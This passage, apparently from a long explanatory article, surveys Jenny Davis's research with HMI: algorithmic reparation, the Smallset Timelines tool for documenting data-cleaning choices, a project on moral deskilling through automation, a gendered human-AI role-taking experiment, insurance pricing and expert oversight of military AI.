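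Participants of all kinds liked the equal algorithm and disliked the one that favoured the privileged, but they split over the one that favoured the marginalised. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated it as highly as the equal algorithm, while conservatives thought it as unfair as the one that favoured the privileged. In the bail experiment, members of racial minorities supported it and members of the dominant group opposed it. Lima and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised.

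This fits the authors' prediction, but another result is awkward for them. Before the description, some participants read two paragraphs explaining that the field in question had long discriminated against some groups. Reading them did not change participants' opinion of the algorithm that favoured the marginalised. Two paragraphs are unlikely to change a lifelong belief, and naming a group might have made them more or less persuasive. Still, the finding suggests that reparative designers cannot rely on information alone to win support.

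### From the article to the book

HMI's clearest link to algorithmic reparation is a workshop at the University of Michigan on 30 September and 1 October 2022. Williams and Davis directed it, and HMI hosted it with two Michigan centres and one at the University of Notre Dame. Davis lists a $25,000 grant for the work from Michigan's National Center for Institutional Diversity. The speakers included lawyers, a computer scientist and an organiser against police technology. The hosts sharpened the article's criticism in their announcement, *Algorithmic Reparation Workshop* (University of Michigan, 2022), writing that fairness "approximates colorblind racism".

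HMI's founding statement called for machine intelligence that "sees the world fairly and chooses justly". Davis's position is worded very differently, but it too starts from the claim that these systems cannot be neutral, and "chooses justly" is broad enough to include redress. The two positions differ over "sees the world fairly", because a program could represent an unjust society with perfect accuracy and, in Davis's view, still reproduce its injustice.

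HMI's founding statement offered a choice between designing morally defensible machines and building the next industrial revolution on immoral ones. Davis and her co-authors added the option of not building. HMI's commitment to democratic legitimacy raises a problem for Davis and her co-authors, because the only design that both sides in the experiments approved of was the algorithm that treats everyone equally.

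The article proposed two ways to put reparation into practice. One was to bring in archivists and curators, who have long experience deciding what to collect, with whose consent, and what to leave alone. The other was to share power over a system with the people it affects. In 2023 Google gave Davis and Williams $60,000 for a project taking the second approach, "Algorithmic Reparation + Participatory ML", which ran until 2024. They do not appear to have published separate results from it. Williams has since created and tested "best practices" for technology companies and scholars, according to Mozilla's *Senior Fellow, Trustworthy AI*.

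Other researchers developed the idea in different ways, often in Big Data & Society, where the original article had appeared. *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova and Ma, 2023) applied it to the terms of service that companies impose on users. *Repairing the harm* (Peterson-Salahuddin, 2024) applied it to automated moderation of hate speech, which can silence the people it is supposed to protect. In *Computational reparations as generative justice* (Eglash, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), repair means making a community productive again after others have extracted value from it.

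The most concrete version concerns housing. *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (So and D'Ignazio, 2023) used computational methods to compare US lending programmes for disadvantaged borrowers, and found that race-conscious programmes would do more to close the racial gap in housing wealth. The paper called this another possible meaning of "algorithmic reparations". The algorithm estimates what a policy would achieve, and people decide whether to adopt it. This avoids some of the problems with the hiring and bail redesigns, because the reparation is a public programme with a budget rather than an adjustment hidden inside a score.

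*Reparations of the horse?* (Doyle, Alvarez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) is a more critical response, and its subtitle refers to "overspecialized remedies". The title probably alludes to an old legal argument that a "law of the horse" would be a poor subject to study, because general rules on sales and injuries already cover horses. The parallel worry is that algorithms may not need their own kind of reparation. If the injustice lies in policing or housing, a remedy aimed at the software may address only a small part of it. Davis and her co-authors had conceded in 2021 that any algorithmic solution is partial and needs legal and institutional change alongside it.

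Davis and Williams, without Yang, expanded the argument into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*, which the University of California Press published on 2 June 2026, after HMI had ended. It covers more areas than the article, from law and health care to dating, on which Williams had already written a book. The publisher describes algorithms in it as "entry points and levers" for social change, a more modest role than a complete remedy. The book also returns to the legal barrier that the article had left unresolved. In an endorsement, the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun mentions its rethinking of employment discrimination law and its analyses of the obstacles to reparation.

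Chun and two other scholars praise the book warmly, but publishers choose endorsements to sell books, and no independent review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Davis and Williams explain why algorithmic fairness "perpetually fails". To show that reparation does better, someone would need to run a reparative system alongside a fairness-adjusted one, in the same court or company, and compare what happened to the people each system scored.

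## Joint work with computer scientists, philosophers and insurers, 2021 to 2025

Any comparison between algorithms depends on data that somebody has already prepared. Analysts choose which records to keep, how to fill in blanks and how to sort people into categories, and these choices usually stay in code that few people read. Davis's most detailed work with HMI's computer scientists was on a tool that makes these choices visible. Lucchesi, Kuhnert, Davis and Xie presented it at FAccT in *Smallset Timelines* (2022).

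Lydia Lucchesi was a doctoral student at ANU, and the tool became the centre of her thesis. HMI helped fund the work, Xie supervised it and Davis sat on the supervisory panel. In the thesis, Lucchesi thanked Davis for teaching her concepts and methods from the social sciences.

### Why cleaning data involves social choices

In *Visualisation and Software to Communicate Data Preprocessing Decisions*, Lucchesi (2024) gives an example from US home lending. Two fictional researchers, Alice and Bob, use real 2019 loan records from Philadelphia County to compare how often lenders turned down white Hispanic and white non-Hispanic applicants. Applicants could list up to five races, so both researchers first reduce the answers to "white" or "not white", counting someone who listed white and Asian as not white.

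Some applicants gave their ethnicity but not their race, or the reverse. Alice drops these applicants, while Bob keeps them and fills each blank with the most common answer, so 144 Hispanic applicants with no recorded race are counted as white.

| Hispanic applicants | Number | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as white (Alice's group) | 662 | 66 (9.97%) |
| Race missing | 144 | 32 (22.22%) |
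| Both together (Bob's group) | 806 | 98 (12.16%) |

The choice makes little difference for white non-Hispanic applicants, for whom Alice gets 5.52% and Bob 5.55%. The gap between the two ethnic groups is therefore 4.45 percentage points in Alice's audit and 6.61 in Bob's, or about 50% larger in Bob's.

Neither researcher is plainly right, because Alice leaves out people whom lenders rejected unusually often and Bob assigns a race to people who did not state one. Neither gap measures discrimination, since Lucchesi kept the example simple and did not adjust for income or loan size. But someone who read only the final percentages would not know that the size of the gap depended on how a researcher handled 144 blanks.

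### How a Smallset Timeline works

A Smallset is usually five to 15 rows from a dataset. The Timeline is a series of pictures of those rows at successive stages of data cleaning. Colours show which cells an analyst has edited, added, deleted or left alone, and a caption under each picture explains the step.

To make the figure, an analyst needs the original dataset and the script that cleans it, written in the programming language R or Python. The analyst adds a comment to the script wherever a picture would be useful, giving the name of the data and a caption. A single command in the smallsets software package then selects the rows, takes the pictures and draws the figure.

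The *smallsets User Guide* demonstrates this on an artificial dataset of 100 rows and eight columns, C1 to C8. The script has three steps:

1. Remove every row in which C2 is false.
2. Fill the blanks in C6 and C8 with the average of the column, and delete C7 because too many of its values are missing.
3. Add a new column, C9, which is the sum of C3 and C4.

Four of the 100 rows show how differently the same script can treat different records.

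| Row | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kept | C6 and C8 filled, C7 deleted | C9 = 33 + 199 = 232 |
| 2 | Kept | C7 deleted | C9 = 31 + 161 = 192 |
| 3 | Deleted | | |
| 5 | Kept | C8 filled, C7 deleted | C9 = 32 + 115 = 147 |

Even this artificial example contains judgements. C7 lacks 44% of its values and C8 lacks 19%, and the analyst has decided that only C7 lacks too many. The order of the steps also matters, because the script calculates the averages after step 1, so the values it fills in depend on which rows it has removed.

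The choice of rows determines what a reader sees. By default the software picks them at random, which can miss a step that affects only a few records. A second method, coverage, requires at least one selected row to change at every step. A third adds variety, by choosing the rows that differ most in how the script treated them. In symbols, z is 1 for a selected row and 0 for any other, K is the number of rows wanted, c is 1 if step h changes row i, and q is the number of cells in which rows i and l end up with different colours. The software then solves this problem:

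maximise Σ q(i,l) × z(i) × z(l), subject to Σ z(i) = K and Σ c(i,h) × z(i) ≥ 1 for every step h

Rows 1 and 2 in the table differ in two cells, C6 and C8. Rows 1 and 3 differ in eight of the nine cells; the exception is C7, which is deleted in both. Other things being equal, the software shows row 3 rather than row 2 beside row 1.

The guide shows why variety is worth the extra computing time. When selecting for coverage alone, the software chose rows 27, 42, 95, 96 and 99, none of which had a blank for step 2 to fill. These rows still met the requirement because deleting C7 changes every remaining row. When selecting for variety as well, the software chose rows 3, 32, 80, 97 and 99. Automatic selection also discourages analysts from picking rows that hide an awkward change, although they can still enter row numbers by hand.

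### What the case studies found

The 2022 paper tested the tool on two real problems. The first involved a set of NASA records that researchers use to build programs that predict software faults. One dataset, CM1, has 505 rows, and 161 of them lack a value for "decision density", which is one count divided by another. The blanks occur where both counts are zero. Some researchers drop rows with missing data, which would discard almost a third of this dataset. The Timeline shows an analyst entering zero instead and explaining why. The analyst then removes 49 duplicates and two rows with contradictory labels. Duplicates could put the same record in both the training and test data.

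The second case is more relevant to Davis's criticism of algorithmic fairness. Lucchesi and colleagues used 2015 census survey data to predict whether people in California, Connecticut and Utah had incomes above a threshold. Fairness researchers often test their methods on such data, and a common filter removes anyone who reported an income of $100 or less or no usual working hours.

With this filter, 43.8% of the women in the California data were above a threshold of $36,000. Without it, 29.4% were, because dropping the filter added 65,531 women, about nine in ten of whom were below the threshold. In effect, the filter determines whether the population that the algorithm is supposed to treat fairly includes women without paid work.

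The team then trained a standard statistical model under four combinations of filter and threshold, and measured how differently it treated men and women. In California, the difference in demographic parity, meaning the share of each group that the model predicts to be above the threshold, changed significantly with the combination. This difference did not change significantly in Connecticut or Utah, but Utah did show a significant change in equality of opportunity, which compares how often the model correctly classifies the people in each group who are above the threshold.

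Two teams could therefore test the same fairness method on the same survey and reach different conclusions. This possibility gives Davis some technical support, since a fairness score depends on decisions analysts make before calculating it. It does not show that the scores are useless, and the paper's modest remedy is for analysts to report what they did.

### Davis's part, and what users thought

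Davis's influence is clearest in the paper's account of the software's design, which starts from her definition of affordance and links each feature to an intended use. Writing captions should make analysts reflect on their decisions, and reading them should help others repeat or criticise the work. In Davis's framework, the software "requests" a justification but does not "demand" one, because analysts can describe a step in a caption without defending it.

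The home-loan example shows how much this leaves to the analyst. Bob's caption gives the number of Hispanic applicants with no recorded race and explains why he counted them as white. It omits their 22% rejection rate, which a critic would most need to know. A few coloured rows cannot show that rate either, because they illustrate a change without measuring its effect on the result.

In August 2023 Lucchesi discussed the tool with 13 people who prepare data in their work, in four online group sessions of about an hour each. Another professor, Kate Henne, had suggested the method. Several participants rarely explained their data cleaning to outsiders, and one said of the code that "nobody has ever asked me about it or for it". Some had written privately to other researchers to ask how those researchers had prepared a dataset, but did not always find out.

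Most participants liked the pictures, and several wanted to use them to catch their own mistakes. Their main objections were that the software could not handle free text, combine datasets or follow work spread over several scripts. Both participants who had already tried the software had been unable to use it because of this last limit. Others worried about the time it would take, or about analysts choosing flattering rows.

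The reactions are encouraging, but Lucchesi recruited the participants through her own network and moderated the groups herself, and most participants had only watched a demonstration. The study did not test whether writing captions improves anyone's decisions. One participant said that a Timeline would make them more confident that its maker knew what they were doing, which could be a problem if the figure is clear but the decision is poor.

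### Does automation weaken moral judgement?

The moral skill project was about the risk that people who hand moral decisions to machines lose the ability to make them. The Templeton World Charity Foundation gave it $233,680 for July 2021 to June 2024. Lazar directed it with Claire Benn as co-director, and Davis, Colin Klein and Toni Erskine were chief investigators.

The team planned to examine two arguments. The first is that moral judgement is a practical skill that people learn by using it, so automation deprives them of practice. The premise about how people learn is disputed, because they might also learn moral judgement by study. The second argument starts from evidence that people defer to automated systems, which often give verdicts without reasons. The team imagined an AI that replaced a high court and ruled without explanation, so that lawyers learned to predict its rulings and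 stopped reasoning about the law.

Loss of skill would matter most when the machine failed. An automated system takes over the easy cases people learn from and leaves them the hard ones. Moral standards also change, and people need enough skill to notice when a system trained on old decisions has fallen behind. Among other remedies, the team proposed sending people a random sample of decisions to keep them in practice. It also expected some gains from automation. For example, a parent whose robot cooks dinner might have more time for the children.

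The team planned to draw its experiments from social psychology. In one design, participants would make moral decisions themselves, make them jointly with a machine or leave them entirely to the machine. They would then have a chance to cheat on another task. More cheating after full automation would suggest that delegation affects behaviour. It would be weaker evidence of lost skill, because losing a skill probably takes much longer than a laboratory session and differs from a temporary lapse in honesty. The work suited Davis's training, but the team did not publicly assign it to anyone, and the project appears not to have produced any such experiment.

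The published work was mainly philosophical. Lazar and Nick Schuster, the project's postdoctoral researcher, argued that recommendation algorithms can interfere with people's ability to attend to what matters morally. Benn and Lazar discussed the project on Australian national radio. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar later called it "speculative" and recalled that Schuster could not join until Australia reopened its borders after the worst of the pandemic.

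At the time, Lazar thought it hopeless to aim for even minimal moral competence in AI systems. He now believes that language models probably reason about morality better than the median human. They also give reasons, which weakens the comparison with the silent court. But the worry about practice is now stronger, because people have more cause to delegate to a machine that gives good advice.

### Imagining what a machine feels

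Davis carried out an experiment on people and AI in these years, separately from the moral skill project. The US Army Research Office paid for it through a grant to the psychologist Daniel Shank. Its only links to HMI were Davis's own position there and comments on drafts from several members, including Benn and Erskine.

Davis's earlier research with Tony Love examined role-taking, which they divided into perspective taking (working out what others think and feel) and empathy (sharing their feelings). Studies had repeatedly found that women do more role-taking than men, and people of lower status more than those above them. Building on this work, Davis, Shank, Love and colleagues (2022) asked in *Gender Dynamics in Human-AI Role-Taking* whether these patterns hold when the other party is a machine.

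Participants recruited online read a story of about 300 words by a low-paid worker who feared losing a job in a call centre or an aged care home. The researchers attributed the story at random to a human or an AI, named either Rebecca or Rob. Since the text was otherwise the same, any average difference within a setting should come from the label.

Participants then described what the narrator was thinking and feeling. Two assistants independently scored each answer from 0 to 4, with one point each for attempting the task, using more than two descriptions, giving reasons and relating to the story. Their scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88 for the whole scale. For empathy, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much the story had moved them. The researchers excluded anyone who could not remember the narrator's industry or whether the narrator was a human, a cat, a robot or a Martian.

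People engaged more with human narrators than with AI ones. Among readers of the human version, women scored higher than men, and Rob drew a stronger response than Rebecca, as earlier research would predict. With AI narrators, these patterns changed and in some cases reversed. In their edited volume of *Advances in Group Processes*, Kalkhoff, Thye and Lawler (2022) reported that men tended to role-take more actively than women with the AI.

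The scoring complicates the comparison between humans and machines. Participants who answered that an AI cannot think or feel scored zero for perspective taking, the same as someone who made no effort. Part of the difference may therefore reflect a reasonable belief about machines. This matters less for the reversal between men and women, unless they hold different beliefs about AI. The researchers also deliberately exaggerated how expressively an AI could write, though modern chatbots soon made such writing ordinary.

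Later research suggests that some gender biases do extend to machines. LMU's *Humans bring gender bias to interactions with AI* describes an experiment in which over 400 people played a game where they could cooperate with a partner or exploit them. Participants exploited AI partners labelled female even more than they exploited women, and distrusted AI partners labelled male about as much as they distrusted men. Exploitation and empathy differ, so this result and the reversal in role-taking could both be correct.

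### From insurance to the use of force

In 2022 Davis also contributed to a practical guide from the Gradient Institute, HMI's partner in ethical machine learning, that helps organisations manage the risks of automated decision systems. Her share of the work is unclear.

Davis joined Lazar, the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall and others in an Australian Research Council project on AI in insurance. Insurance is a hard case for her views on fairness because insurers openly charge people according to risk, and machine learning lets them estimate that risk in finer detail. Suppose one household faces average flood losses of $500 a year and another $3,500. Before adding its own costs, an insurer that cannot tell the households apart might charge each $2,000. One that can would charge the first $500 and the second $3,500.

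The higher price is accurate, but the household may live on a flood plain because it could not afford to live elsewhere. Reparation would require someone else to pay part of the bill, whether other customers, shareholders or taxpayers. Davis does not appear to have published findings from the project on who should pay.

In 2024 Davis argued that human experts should become more important in governments' decisions to use military force as AI tools come into use, and called for "experts-in-the-loop". This is stricter than the usual demand for a human in the loop. An official could meet the usual demand by approving whatever the machine recommends, but an expert should know enough to challenge the recommendation.

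The moral skill project suggests an objection. If people lose skill when they defer to automated systems and stop practising, experts who mostly review a machine's assessments may gradually become less expert. The project's remedy, giving people a random sample of decisions to make, would suit loan applications because there are thousands of them, but governments seldom decide whether to go to war. Their experts would have to practise on simulated crises, and in a real one they might have too little time to question the machine's assessments.

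This is the closest Davis has come to the subject of catastrophic risk from AI. She does not appear to have commented publicly on that risk or on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as they should. Lazar has moved much further toward these subjects, and now treats the moral competence of language models as a requirement for aligning them.
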